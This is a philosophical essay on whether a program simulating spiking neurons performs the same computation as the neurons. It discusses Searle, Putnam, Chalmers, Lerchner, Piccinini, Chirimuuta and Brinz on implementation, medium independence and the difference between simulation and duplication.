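Living cortex also seems to be sensitive to small disturbances. London, Roth and colleagues found in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* that these disturbances grow in cortical networks, with one extra spike setting off a cascade of others. They took this as evidence that cortex carries information mainly in firing rates, since precise spike times would be unreliable in such a network.

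### Is a statistical match enough?

Since exact spike patterns diverge, researchers usually check network simulations by comparing statistics. In the 2018 study, van Albada and colleagues compared how often neurons fired, how irregular the gaps between spikes were and how strongly pairs of neurons were correlated. The NEST and SpiNNaker simulations matched well on these measures, although their individual spikes differed.

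This is a sensible standard for checking software. If a correct simulation had to reproduce every spike, two copies of the same program could fail the test just because they ran on different machines. No program could emulate a chaotic network for long if emulation meant following one particular run state by state. Brains would fail too, because the same cortex responds differently to the same stimulus from one occasion to the next.

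But two networks can match in their overall statistics without performing the same computation. A calculator could display each digit as often as a working one does and still get every sum wrong. *Constructive community race* (2025), a review of work on the same cortical model, recommends averaging over at least ten random seeds, each of which gives the network different connections. Networks with different wiring can therefore pass the usual tests of equivalence. That is fine for studying a typical patch of cortex, but not for reproducing what a particular circuit does with a particular input.

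A better test would give the program and the neurons the same inputs and check whether their responses differ by more than the neurons' own responses vary when an input is repeated. How closely the spike times have to match would depend on their role in the circuit. For the moth that flees from bats, a program would pass if it produced the right spike frequency for each loudness. A model of a circuit that locates sounds by small timing differences would have to match the spike times more closely.

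For much of the cortex, nobody knows which of these cases is the right comparison. *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* describes whether spike counts or spike times encode information as an open question, and cites precise patterns that recur when an animal receives the same stimulus. London and colleagues' evidence favours rates, but a newer experiment suggests that rates may not be enough. In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, researchers used light to trigger spikes in single neurons of awake mice and found that responses spread quickly through the surrounding network. From those responses they could work out where the spikes had started, despite large fluctuations in background activity. If the brain also uses this information, a program with the right average rates might still lose information that matters.

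Learning makes the test harder. When synapses change according to the order of spikes, two runs whose spike times differ by a fraction of a millisecond can end up with different connections and later respond differently to the same input. Two brains that began in almost the same state might also diverge this way. A fair comparison would then have to cover both how the network fires while learning and what it tends to learn from a given series of inputs.

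## Is a simulated computation still a computation?

John Searle made two arguments against the computer model of the mind that are easy to confuse. His objections would apply even to a program that matched a circuit of neurons spike for spike. In 1980, he granted that a computer runs a program but denied that running a program is enough for having a mind. In 1990, he argued that whether a machine runs a program depends on how someone uses or describes it, and so is not a fact about the machine itself. A person could accept either argument and reject the other.

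### The brain simulator and the water pipes

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese texts and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to identify incoming characters by shape alone and to choose which characters to hand out in response. His answers become as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he does everything a computer running the same program would do, Searle concludes that the computer wouldn't understand Chinese either.

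Some critics replied that Searle had picked the wrong program. They imagined a program that simulates the actual sequence of neuron firings in the brain of a Chinese speaker who reads a story and answers questions about it. If the speaker understands the story, they said, surely the machine running the program does too. The program in this "brain simulator reply" is a much larger version of the spiking-neuron programs that neuroscientists already run.

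Searle answered with a thought experiment in which a man operates a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese characters come in, the man looks up which valves to turn on and off, and after all the right "firings" the answer comes out at the far end. Searle thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that the two together don't understand it either, because the man could do all the firings in his head and still not understand Chinese, even though no part of the system would then lie outside him. Searle concludes that the program simulates only the "formal shadow" of the brain's activity and omits its causal properties, above all its ability to produce mental states.

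The step in which the man does everything in his head is weak. A laptop can emulate a calculator with an eight-digit display. The emulated calculator reports an error for 99,999,999 + 1, but the laptop can compute the sum, even though the calculator is entirely inside the laptop. An inner system can therefore have a limit that the outer system lacks, so we can't infer what a system inside the man lacks from what the man lacks.

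This doesn't show that the pipes understand anything. Searle says that the only reason to posit a second, Chinese-speaking system in the man is that he gives the right answers, and that the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. That's a fair reply to someone who relies on the answers alone, but the brain simulator reply offers another reason, that the system goes through the same steps as a brain that does understand.

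Searle also says that a formal program's only causal power is to produce the program's next stage when a machine runs it. His opponents may think this is the power that matters. David Chalmers, and more recently Kanai and Ma, have argued that a system with the brain's causal organisation would share its conscious properties, whatever the system was made of. Searle's water pipes are a poor test of that claim. In his description the man looks up which valves to turn, so the flow in one pipe need not affect the flow in the next, whereas one neuron's spike does affect the next neuron.

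### Storms, milk and money

Searle supports his conclusion by comparing a simulated brain with other simulations. No one thinks a simulation of a five-alarm fire will burn down the neighbourhood, or that a simulated rainstorm will leave us drenched. No one expects milk from a simulation of lactation or sugar from a simulation of photosynthesis. Searle thinks mental states are biological products too, so we shouldn't expect understanding from a simulation of the brain. He allows that something other than neurons might also produce them, for example in Martians with a different chemistry, and treats this as an empirical question.

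The comparisons show only that simulating a thing doesn't always produce it. Whether it does depends on the thing. A simulated calculator really adds, although a simulated stomach digests nothing. Searle himself later pointed out that a word processor simulates a typewriter. A letter written on a word processor is a real letter, even though no metal type strikes a ribbon.

Money is a harder case. A bank keeps its customers' deposits as numbers in a database, and those deposits are real money. Suppose the bank also runs a copy of the database to train new staff. The copy performs the same additions and subtractions, but nobody can buy anything with its balances, because people and courts treat only the original records as claims on the bank. So even when something doesn't depend on a particular material, it may require more than the right computation.

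The philosopher John Haugeland drew a related distinction between imitation and synthetic things in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985). An imitation diamond is a fake, but a synthetic diamond is a real diamond made in a factory. Jack Copeland's 1993 introduction to the philosophy of AI similarly separated two senses of "simulation". A simulation in the first sense lacks essential features of the original, as an actor's death on stage does. A simulation in the second sense has all the essential features and differs only in how it was produced, like coal made in a laboratory. Searle's warning against confusing simulation with duplication applies only to the first sense. We can't tell which sense fits a simulated brain without knowing the essential features of a mind, and no one has an account of minds comparable to the chemical account of diamond as carbon with a certain crystal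 structure.

We can say what it takes to implement a computation, and only some simulations of a computation do so. A program that predicts how quickly a calculator's battery will run down during a long sum simulates the calculator without doing the sum. Another program might replay a recording of yesterday's display. It shows 12 after the user enters 7 + 5, but it would also show 12 if the user entered 7 + 6, so it doesn't add. A program that emulates the calculator's chip does add. For neural computation, it remains an open question whether the simulation's vehicles must also match the brain's.

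If what matters about neurons is the computation they perform, the storm comparison begs the question, because it assumes that neural processing is like rain rather than like addition.

Searle anticipated this reply, which he described as the view that brains and computers process information while fires and rainstorms do not. He answered that if processing information requires understanding what the information means, computers don't do it. If it only requires a system to take something in, transform it and put something out, he argued, then stomachs and hurricanes do it too, and we learn nothing special from the brain's resemblance to a computer. But a definition can fall well between these two. Under the mechanistic account of computation, for instance, calculators compute even though they understand nothing, while hurricanes don't because their parts have no functions.

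He returned to the reply in 1990 with the example of seeing a car coming towards him. A computational model of vision takes in a description of the light on his retina and prints the sentence "There is a car coming toward me". In his brain, by contrast, chemical and electrical events lead to a visual experience as concrete as a hurricane. The example is a good objection to the view that printing the sentence is the same as seeing the car. It is a weaker objection to the brain simulator, which also tracks the activity of the neurons between the retinal image and the sentence.

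Searle can still say that the brain makes experience as a gland makes milk. Suppose a gland uses the levels of two hormones to compute how much milk to release. A program that simulated the gland could perform the same computation without making any milk. If the brain is like this gland, a simulation of it might perform all of its computations without producing experience. The reply from calculators shows that simulated computation can be real computation, but it is therefore an incomplete defence of simulated minds.

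### The wall that runs WordStar

Searle's 1990 argument would undermine even this, because it denies that anything computes independently of an observer. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* compares computers with carburettors. Manufacturers can make a carburettor from brass or steel but not from pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect. Computer scientists do say that trained pigeons could form a computer, because they require only that someone can treat the system's states as 0s and 1s that change in the right order. Searle thinks this requirement is too easy to meet. He claims that, by this standard, the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program.

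Searle stressed that this was a new argument. The Chinese room was meant to show that syntax, the formal manipulation of symbols, does not supply meaning. There he had assumed that a computer's syntax was unproblematic, but he now called that assumption a mistake, because nothing in physics makes a voltage a symbol. His view of the brain changed accordingly, from writing in 1980 that it is of course a digital computer, since everything is, to saying in 1990 that this claim has no clear sense. He developed the argument further in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992).

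Hilary Putnam had offered a proof of a similar result in 1988, which works by matching physical states to program states. Suppose that a run of WordStar passes through a million states, and that over the same period the wall's molecules pass through a million arrangements without ever exactly repeating one. If we label the first arrangement with the first state of WordStar, the second with the second, and so on, then under this labelling the wall has gone through the whole run.

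As with the rock that warmed in the morning sun, the usual reply appeals to counterfactuals, or what would have happened under other conditions. If the user typed K during the recorded run, WordStar's rules also determine what would have happened if the user had typed L, but the labels on the wall don't. A passing lorry could also shake the molecules into arrangements that have no labels. Whoever made the labels also needed a computer that was actually running WordStar to know what to write on them. A laptop running a model of neurons does have the right counterfactuals.

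Chalmers showed in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that matching a program's counterfactual behaviour is not quite enough for an object to run that program. Suppose an object contains a clock, which never returns to an earlier state, and a dial, which stays at 1 or 2 once someone has set it. Any program that needs no input and can start in state A or state B can be mapped onto this object. Dial setting 1 stands for starting in A, and 2 stands for starting in B. If the program would be in state C three steps after starting in A, then "dial at 1, clock at 3" stands for C, and the other combinations are assigned states in the same way. This mapping fits what would have happened with the dial at the other setting, as well as what did happen. If that were enough, a rock with a clock and a dial would run every program of this kind.

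His remedy was to require that separate parts of the program correspond to separate parts of the object, and that those parts affect one another as the program specifies. The clock and the dial don't affect each other. In a neural program, the voltages of two connected neurons are stored in different places in memory, and one affects the other. A wall is very unlikely to have parts that depend on one another in this way.

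Searle agrees that a better definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that his wall is running WordStar. Such a definition might require causal relations between program states, or require the machine to be programmable and controllable. But he thinks this wouldn't solve the deeper problem that a physical state is a computational state only relative to someone who gives it a computational role. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument* derives this conclusion from the claim that anything can run any program. On that reconstruction, the counterfactual reply would defeat the whole argument. Searle himself treats the claim about walls as a symptom of the deeper problem, so on his view the argument survives the reply.

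Searle compares computations to chairs. We could find a natural object shaped like a chair, but it would not function as a chair until somebody treated it as one. Similarly, he allows that we might find in a brain a pattern of events with the same structure as a program on his computer, but he denies that this would amount to finding a computation. The analogy is not very convincing if the pattern includes the right counterfactual dependences. Being a chair depends on users because chairs are for sitting on. An observer can decide to call a certain voltage 1, but that decision does not affect how the next circuit responds to the voltage. If computation consists in dependences of this kind, it is a property of the machine.

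Requiring the right counterfactuals rules out nearly all the programs that someone might read into a wall, but a laptop may still perform several computations, at different levels of detail. The requirement doesn't settle which of them, if any, the neurons perform. It also doesn't settle whether performing that computation is enough for having a mind, which was the subject of the 1980 argument.

Even if Searle's 1990 argument succeeded, it would not show that neurons perform a computation that the laptop only simulates. Searle says that the user supplies the interpretation for the computers we buy in shops. The laptop would then compute relative to its user, but the brain has no user, so it would not compute even in that sense. There would therefore be no neural computation for the laptop to perform or simulate.

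### The abstraction fallacy

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, draws on both of Searle's themes. He starts from the usual condition for implementation and asks where its abstract states, and the mapping from physical states to them, come from. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Physical processes, at the scale of brains and computers, are continuous and do not come with symbols attached.
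2. For such a process to count as computation, someone must sort its states into a finite alphabet and give the symbols a meaning.
3. Only an agent that has experiences can do this, because concepts such as "red" come from experiences of red things.
4. So computation presupposes consciousness and cannot produce it.

Lerchner calls the agent who interprets a machine's physical states a *mapmaker*. The abstraction fallacy is mistaking the mapmaker's description for the physical process. His argument covers analog and neuromorphic machines as well as digital ones, since someone has to interpret their states too. Like Searle, he allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but only because of its physical constitution, not its program.

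The second premise depends on a distinction between *discretization* and *alphabetization*. A transistor that settles at five volts has discretized a continuous quantity, and Lerchner accepts that this is a physical fact. Alphabetization is the further act of counting the stable state as the symbol 1. He notes that a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event but makes no difference to the computation, and he credits the mapmaker with treating the two voltages as the same. But if both voltages are above the next gate's threshold, the gate also responds to them in the same way, whether or not anyone interprets them. The mapmaker then only chooses the name "1", and the circuit would work just as well if the engineers had called that state 0.

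Lerchner also supports the second premise with what he calls the melody paradox. A device steps through a fixed series of voltages, which an observer can read as a tune with one key, as the same tune backwards with another, and as share prices with a third. Nothing in the voltages favours any of these readings. This is a good argument against the view that the voltages have a meaning of their own. However, an account like Piccinini's, which does not require a computing system to represent anything, can treat the tune and the share prices as two interpretations of a single computation. Lerchner's better point is that observers can also divide the voltages more coarsely or more finely, and so find a different set of states. How the device's other parts respond to the voltages will rule out many of these divisions, though perhaps not all.

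The conclusion would not follow even if the premises were true. Parents have to exist before their child does, but the child is still a new conscious being. Similarly, a conscious engineer may have to exist before any computer does, but this doesn't show that a computer could never give rise to a second conscious subject. Lerchner would reply that the computation exists only in the engineer's interpretation, so it can't give rise to anything. A functionalist, who thinks that a system's organisation determines whether it has a mind, shouldn't accept that description, because the functionalist's claim is about how the machine's states affect one another, and they do so whether or not anyone interprets them.

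Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, whatever the voltage stands for, so pain plays no part in the switching. But a neuron also fires because its voltage crosses a threshold. If this kind of explanation rules out a causal role for experience in the chip, it seems to rule one out in the brain too. Lerchner avoids that result by holding that experience is itself a physical state of the organism. A functionalist can similarly say that an experience is a pattern of physical causes and so has whatever effects the pattern has. Lerchner therefore needs a separate reason for thinking that living tissue can constitute experience but a pattern of causes in a chip can't.

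*From Maps to Metabolism*, by J. Mark Bishop and Slawomir Nasuto, defends him against the mechanistic account. Bishop and Nasuto accept that tying computation to the organised parts of a mechanism is a real advance, but they deny that it removes the mapmaker. Someone still has to decide which differences between states count, where the system ends and how the model's variables correspond to the system's parts. They make the same objection to the test for models of mechanisms that Kaplan developed with Carl Craver, which they think limits the acceptable descriptions without making any of them independent of an observer.

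Physics doesn't pick out a single description of a system, but whether a given description is true isn't up to us. Geographers have to decide where a mountain ends before they can give its volume, but once they have decided, the volume is a fact about the rock. Likewise, once we have chosen which states and boundaries to use in describing a laptop, it is a fact about the laptop whether those states depend on one another as a computation requires. The choice still matters when we compare two systems, because the laptop and the neurons it simulates may match under one choice and differ under another.

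Bishop and Nasuto also raise the problem of normativity. A calculator that shows 13 for 7 + 5 has made a mistake, even though its circuits have followed the laws of physics. The answer is wrong only by a standard that the calculator's designers set. Bishop and Nasuto think that a conscious system needs standards of its own, and they look for these in metabolism, the process by which a living thing keeps itself going. This argument is more promising than the one about mapmakers because it identifies something that a cell has and a laptop lacks. But it is a claim about what consciousness needs, and a functionalist would ask why the standards have to come from metabolism.

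### Which level of description matters

Lerchner's version of the storm comparison is that a graphics processor simulating photosynthesis makes no glucose. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) give a reply to Searle that also applies to Lerchner. They argue that a simulated calculator is a real calculator, while a simulated storm is not a real storm, because different levels of description matter in the two cases. A calculator only has to be right at the level of arithmetic, whatever circuits it runs on, but a storm has to be right at the level of air and water. The simulation objection assumes that minds are like storms in this respect, which is the question in dispute.

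The criticism is fair when applied to the storm and glucose comparisons, but not to everything Searle wrote. He offered the Chinese room as a reason for thinking that the level of the program is the wrong one. Anyone who finds it convincing has an argument for treating minds like storms, but the storm comparison only illustrates that argument and gives no further reason to someone who is unconvinced.

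Chandaria and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a system's organisation might determine whether it is conscious: its behaviour, its computations, its intrinsic causal structure, its organisation as a living thing, and its relation to its environment. They treat theories that require a particular material as adding constraints to these levels. A program that simulated every neuron in a brain might reproduce the brain's behaviour and, if vehicles don't matter, its computations. It would not be a living thing, and unless connected to a body, it would lack the brain's relation to an environment. Intrinsic causal structure is the hardest level to judge, because a processor that updates one neuron after another preserves the dependencies among the neurons' states, but with physical parts that are connected quite differently.

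## When do two physical systems perform the same computation?

Whether a laptop running a model of spiking neurons performs the same computation as the neurons depends on how much the two systems must have in common. We could apply at least five standards. A good digital model meets the weakest and fails the strictest, and most of the disagreement is about the ones in between.

### From the same answers to the same material

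The weakest standard requires only that the two systems compute the same function from inputs to outputs. Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, gives the example of a half-adder, a device that adds two binary digits. Given 1 and 1, it returns a sum of 0 and carries 1. A half-adder made of transistors computes the same function as one made of vacuum tubes. A digital model of neurons meets this standard if it gives the times at which the neurons would fire for every pattern of incoming spikes, to within the neurons' own variability. The model's inputs and outputs are numerals rather than pulses, so we have to allow for a translation between them. A huge table listing the right output for every input would also meet the standard, without modelling any neurons.

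A stricter standard also requires the same algorithm. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Computation and Cognition* (1984), called two systems *strongly equivalent* only if they reach the same results by the same steps, using the same basic operations. One program might compute 12 × 13 by adding thirteen twelves, while another adds 12 × 10 to 12 × 3. Both get 156, but if the multiplier is 1,300, the first program needs about a hundred times as many additions and the second hardly slows down. Pylyshyn thought psychologists could use similar patterns in people's reaction times to discover which algorithms the mind uses.

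It is unclear whether a digital model of neurons can meet this standard. The program lets the stored voltage leak, adds the input, compares the result with the threshold and schedules a spike. Pylyshyn allowed software to provide a system's basic operations, so each of these steps might count as a basic operation. But in a neuron, charge leaks out while signals are still coming in. The sequence of steps comes from the programmer's method of solving the equation, and another method would have different steps. If neurons compute without a sequence of steps, they have no algorithm for a program to share.

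Two systems share an architecture if they have the same kinds of working parts, connected in the same way. The two half-adders share one because we can divide both into the same logic gates with the same connections. In a circuit of neurons, each neuron is a separate part that acts on its neighbours. In a laptop simulation, one processor updates thousands of neurons in turn. Fuentes points out that when someone cooks a meal, the whole person performs every step, so dividing the task into steps doesn't divide the cook into parts. The processor is rather like the cook, although it stores the neurons' voltages in separate places in memory.

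If two systems must also have the same kind of vehicle, a laptop does not perform the same computation as a brain, because it manipulates strings of digits rather than spike trains, unless the simulated spikes count as vehicles too. A silicon circuit that sends real pulses could still qualify. It would be ruled out only if the systems had to share a medium, a requirement that is plainly too strict for addition and would mean that only nervous tissue, or something chemically very close to it, could perform a neural computation.

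### Mechanisms and mappings

Piccinini's mechanistic account requires a computing system's vehicles to be medium independent. This is a stronger requirement than *multiple realizability*, which requires only that different kinds of mechanism can do the same job. A mousetrap is multiply realizable because it can use a spring, or a laser detector that drops a cage, but it is not medium independent because it always has to act on mice. A device that raises one number to the power of another is medium independent as well as multiply realizable, because it can work on wheel positions, voltages or anything else that varies in enough ways.

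In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Neal Anderson and Piccinini offer a *robust mapping account* of what it takes to implement a computation. They start with a description of a physical system, including its materials and forces, and a mathematical definition of a computation. The system implements the computation if its physical states and changes map onto the computational ones and the mapping meets several strict conditions. One condition, *physical-computational equivalence*, in effect prevents the mapping from doing part of the computation. The labels on Searle's wall would fail this condition, because whoever wrote them had to run the word processor first to know what to write.

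The robust mapping account applies whether or not a system has the function of computing. The mechanistic account requires that function, which provides a standard for when a system computes incorrectly. A calculator that gives the wrong answer malfunctions, as a heart does when it pumps badly. On both accounts, systems made of different materials can perform the same computation.

### Does neural computation need a neuromorphic chip?

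In *Why Computation is Medium Independent*, Anderson and Piccinini (2024) accept that digital computers can simulate neural computations, but claim that reproducing them "requires the construction of neuromorphic chips", whose units are modelled on neurons and synapses.

This claim seems to conflict with medium independence. Anderson and Piccinini say we can use a medium to solve a problem if it can encode the problem and its solution and implement the operations that lead from one to the other. A laptop can encode spike times as numerals and calculate later ones from earlier ones. If neural computation doesn't need a particular medium, it's hard to see why it should need a particular kind of chip.

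A telegraph wire and a flashing lamp can both transmit Morse code, because both allow short signals, long signals and pauses. An operator can read what to send from a sheet of paper printed with dots and dashes, but the paper itself doesn't flash or pause. Morse code therefore doesn't depend on wires or lamps in particular, but a transmission still has to have the right pattern in time. Spike trains may be medium independent in the same limited way.

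Anderson and Piccinini discuss two ways of solving a differential equation. An analog computer can integrate in a single basic operation, while a digital computer uses a numerical algorithm that breaks down into operations such as AND and NOT. Engineers can build either machine in several media. The two machines solve the same problem but perform different kinds of computation. If neural computation is a third kind, a laptop that solves the equations that describe the neurons performs a digital computation that happens to have the same solution.

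So medium independence is consistent with the claim about chips but doesn't support it. The claim rests on the premise that computations differ when their vehicles and basic operations differ. Without that premise, the robust mapping account seems to support the view that the laptop performs the same computation. A mathematician can define a spiking network that changes in discrete steps, and the laptop's memory states map onto that network's states for any input. Anderson and Piccinini could reply that no such definition captures what neurons compute. They allow that some computations in the brain may be so complex that nobody yet understands them fully. But without a definition of the computation, nobody can check whether a neuromorphic chip performs it either.

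We can see more clearly what a laptop lacks by imagining a digital machine that sends real pulses. Suppose engineers replace each neuron in a circuit with a box containing an ordinary clocked processor. When a pulse arrives, the box records the clock tick and updates a stored voltage. When that voltage reaches the threshold, the box sends an electrical pulse down its output wire. The boxes run in real time, so if a neuron would have fired at 2.6, 5.6 and 11.6 milliseconds, its box sends pulses at those times, to the nearest tick.

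Now suppose that one box fires only if pulses from two others arrive within a millisecond of each other. If a technician delays one of the connections by three milliseconds, the box stops firing, just as the neuron would. But if a laptop is running a model of the same circuit, the technician could pause the program for an hour between one spike and the next without affecting the result. To change the result, they would have to change a stored numeral, because the program depends on numerals that stand for the intervals between pulses, not on the physical intervals themselves.

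For many computations this difference would not matter. In Conway's Game of Life, the cells of a grid switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. Fuentes describes a pattern in which blocks of 2,048 by 2,048 cells act as single large cells that obey the same rule, 35,328 times more slowly. The large and small cells perform the same computation, because the rule specifies what happens at each step but not how long a step lasts. Rules for spiking neurons include durations, such as a delay of three milliseconds. Someone who thinks the laptop performs the neurons' computation will say it only has to keep track of these durations. Piccinini's view seems to require the laptop's signals to have these durations, or at least durations in the same proportions.

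The boxes also raise a problem for the claim that spike trains are not strings of digits. At each tick a wire either carries a pulse or doesn't, so for the next box the signal is a string of digits. But a living neuron connected to the same wire would respond to the intervals between pulses, so the same signal would be a string of digits for one receiver and a spike train for another. Denying that the boxes perform a neural computation because they divide time into ticks seems arbitrary, since engineers could make the ticks shorter than any difference in timing that affects a neuron. It's more plausible that the boxes perform the computation, and therefore that digital hardware can. Anderson and Piccinini could accept this if they use "neuromorphic" broadly, as many engineers do, to include some digital chips.

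At most, though, the boxes reproduce the computation that neurons perform together. Each box represents its neuron's rising voltage as a series of numerals, so it only simulates any further computation within the cell. Engineers could also build a larger box to replace ten neurons, or a thousand, with real pulses only on the wires that enter and leave it. A box that replaced the whole circuit would be an ordinary computer with wires for the circuit's inputs and outputs. So there may be no sharp line between reproducing a circuit's computation and simulating it. A machine can reproduce more or less of the computation, depending on how many of the signals inside it are real pulses.

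### Is neural signalling tied to its medium?

Many philosophers think that neural computation must be medium independent because all computation is. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) calls this view common and gives the usual reason for it, which is that we define computations formally and can implement them in many media. Critics have disputed both the claim about all computation and its application to the brain.

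Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, argues that Piccinini faces a dilemma:

1. We might study a system, discover the rule it follows, and infer that its vehicles are medium independent if the rule depends on only some of their properties. But a cylinder lock opens when a key has the right sequence of heights, whatever the key's colour, temperature or metal. The lock also has a function, so it would be a computer. Torque wrenches and garden sprinklers would be computers too.
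2. We might instead start with a rule that someone has defined without mentioning any medium. This works for digital computers, because engineers build them to follow such rules. But brains don't come with definitions attached, so we could never show that they compute.

Maley also rejects two reasons that Piccinini and Bahar gave for thinking that spike trains are medium independent. The first is that neurons produce similar spikes in response to light, sound and touch. Maley replies that this only shows that spikes can have different causes. The second is that silicon circuits can also produce spike trains. This shows that spike trains are multiply realizable, but something can be multiply realizable without being medium independent. A corkscrew, for example, can be built in different ways but has to work on corks.

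I think the lock is a less convincing counterexample than it looks.

On Fuentes's version of the mechanistic account, a computing mechanism must be able to keep its function when its inputs and outputs take other physical forms. A music box fails this condition, because if we ignore its sounds, we may be left with a mathematical pattern but not a music box. The same reasoning seems to exclude the lock, because a lock whose output was a coloured light for "open" or "shut" would not secure a door. A neuron's output, by contrast, often goes only to other neurons, so a different signal might work as well if those neurons could respond to it.

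This reply makes the answer depend on how much of the system we consider, since the nerves that control a moth's wings do have to make muscles contract. In *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, Coelho Mollo identifies a related tension in the mechanistic account. Whether a mechanism fulfils its function depends on the physical properties of what it works on, but those properties are not supposed to affect which computation it performs.

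Maley's own solution requires representation as well as a mechanism, which excludes the lock. A differential gear in a car lets the wheels turn at different speeds, while the same kind of gear in an analog computer does arithmetic because its rotations represent quantities.

Chirimuuta (2024), in *The case against medium independence*, argues from the brain's need to save energy. In a digital computer, only two ranges of voltage matter to the computation. Most of the machine's physical properties play no part in it, and keeping them from interfering takes resources, such as fans to prevent overheating. Brains are under strong pressure to use little energy, so she expects evolution to have produced signals that exploit whatever properties cells already had.

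Chirimuuta compares two ways of sending messages by the positions of sheep on a hillside. One is to put up electric fences, so that the sheep can stand only where the code requires. Building and powering the fences takes a lot of resources, but any objects that can occupy the same positions would then work as well as sheep. The other is to let the sheep roam while the sender and receiver slowly adapt their code to the way sheep move. This takes fewer resources and conveys more information, but the movements depend on hunger, weather and terrain, and replacing the sheep with goats would change the messages. Chirimuuta thinks that the brain is like the roaming flock. If she is right, any abstract description of the brain's signals omits something relevant, and both a laptop and a neuromorphic chip would fall short.

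Anderson and Piccinini reply that Chirimuuta has shown only that the brain's *implementation* of a computation depends on its medium, which is true of every implementation. An efficient biological system and an inefficient electronic one could still perform the same computation. They also point out that engineers have built neuromorphic prototypes that recognise images much more efficiently than digital processors do. These prototypes save energy without using living cells, which weakens her comparison between the brain and today's energy-intensive artificial neural networks.

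Their main reply assumes that we can separate the brain's computation from its implementation, which Chirimuuta doubts. If there is no boundary between the properties that matter to a signal and those that don't, another medium has no definite set of properties to reproduce. But the need to save energy doesn't show that there is no boundary. Natural selection also favours nervous systems that keep working when the temperature changes or some cells die, and these systems must be insensitive to some of their physical properties. Which properties matter is an empirical question. Chirimuuta has argued elsewhere that Piccinini overestimates the role of spikes and underestimates chemical signalling. If so, even boxes that sent perfectly timed pulses would leave out part of what neurons do.

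Some of the dispute arises because "medium independence" has two senses. Williams, in *Two senses of medium independence*, traces one to Haugeland, who called a system medium independent if we can specify it formally without mentioning anything physical. His example was chess, which two people could play from opposite penthouses with 32 radio-controlled helicopters and 64 rooftops. Billiards is not medium independent in this sense, because the size and texture of the table affect the game. In the other sense, we start with a physical mechanism and leave out some of its details, as Piccinini does when he describes neurons by the rate and timing of their spikes.

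Williams's distinction helps explain how neural computation could be medium independent and still need a special chip. The equations of a spiking network are medium independent in Haugeland's sense, and a laptop can solve them just as it can play chess. A spike train is medium independent in the other sense, because it consists of pulses and the intervals between them, whatever the neurons are made of. A laptop represents these pulses and intervals only with numerals.

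Zoe Drayson, who also defends medium independence, asked Piccinini how it fits with his account of mechanisms. In her comment on Anderson and Piccinini's reply, she argues that vehicles described abstractly can't be parts of a mechanism, and those described concretely can't be medium independent. Piccinini answers that an "abstract" vehicle is a concrete aspect of an implementation, which other implementations can share. The interval between two pulses seems to be such an aspect, because it can have causes and effects, and both a neuron and a box that sends pulses can produce it.

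### Simulations and duplicates

Johannes Brinz has proposed a more exact test. Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, treats a scientific model as a mathematical structure with an interpretation. The interpretation specifies which measurable property each variable stands for and which causal processes produce the changes. A system *simulates* a target, relative to a model of it, if the system's measurable properties map onto the model's mathematical states. A system *duplicates* the target, relative to that model, if it meets three conditions:

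1. There is an isomorphism between its measurable properties and the model's mathematical states, meaning a one-to-one match that preserves structure.
2. Its measurable properties are the ones that the model specifies.
3. The causal processes that the model specifies govern its behaviour.

No model fits its target perfectly, so the match in the first condition only has to be as close as the fit we would require of the model.

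Brinz illustrates the definitions with a model of a forest fire that divides the forest into cells, each marked 0 for empty ground, 1 for an unburned tree or 2 for a burning tree. At each step, a tree next to a burning tree catches fire, a burning tree leaves empty ground, and all other cells stay the same. A row that starts as 11210 therefore becomes 12020 and then 20000. A laptop might store each cell in two capacitors, with both discharged for empty ground, only the second charged for an unburned tree and only the first charged for a burning one. The laptop simulates the fire, but its capacitors don't burn or spread heat to each other.

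Students could also act out the model with candles on a chessboard, lighting and removing them as the rules require. The candles have the right properties, since they really can be unburned or burning, but the fire spreads because the students light them, so this is still only a simulation. If the students instead set out matches close enough together for each to light its neighbours, and then light one in the middle, the fire spreads by itself, and the matches duplicate the forest fire relative to the model.

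A system can duplicate a target relative to one model but not another. An artificial heart made of metal and ceramics duplicates a human heart relative to a model of blood flow. Researchers have also printed a heart from human tissue that duplicates a human heart relative to an anatomical model, although it can't yet function as one. Brinz concludes that a duplicate of the brain relative to a detailed biophysical model would need, among other things, ion transport and synapses that depend on dopamine and enzymes, and no existing computer comes close to meeting these requirements.

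Brinz relaxes the second and third conditions for computations because he accepts that computations are medium independent. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, can use voltage or magnetisation, so a magnetic gate duplicates the computation of an electronic one. But a duplicate must still have a measurable property for each variable in the model, and its parts must be organised as the model requires. If a variable rises by half, the corresponding property must also rise by half. A one-tape Turing machine can't duplicate the computation of a two-tape machine, even if it can simulate every step.

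By this test, a laptop does not duplicate the computation of spiking neurons. When the modelled voltage rises, no measurable quantity in the memory rises in proportion. Brinz rejects the reply that the memory has the property of representing the new voltage, because the same bits would represent a different number under another coding scheme, so the property depends on a convention. His argument may overlook the circuit that compares the stored voltage with the threshold. This circuit ranks some patterns of bits above others, whatever anyone takes them to represent, so the patterns have an order that is not merely conventional, although they don't have a size that an instrument could measure directly.

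The boxes that send real pulses seem to duplicate the neurons' computation relative to a model that includes only spike times and connections, because the intervals between their pulses match those in the model. They don't duplicate it relative to a model that also has a variable for each neuron's voltage, because they store the voltage as a numeral. Brinz thinks that some analog chips could duplicate a computation even relative to simple models with continuous variables, but that neural networks held in digital memory could not.

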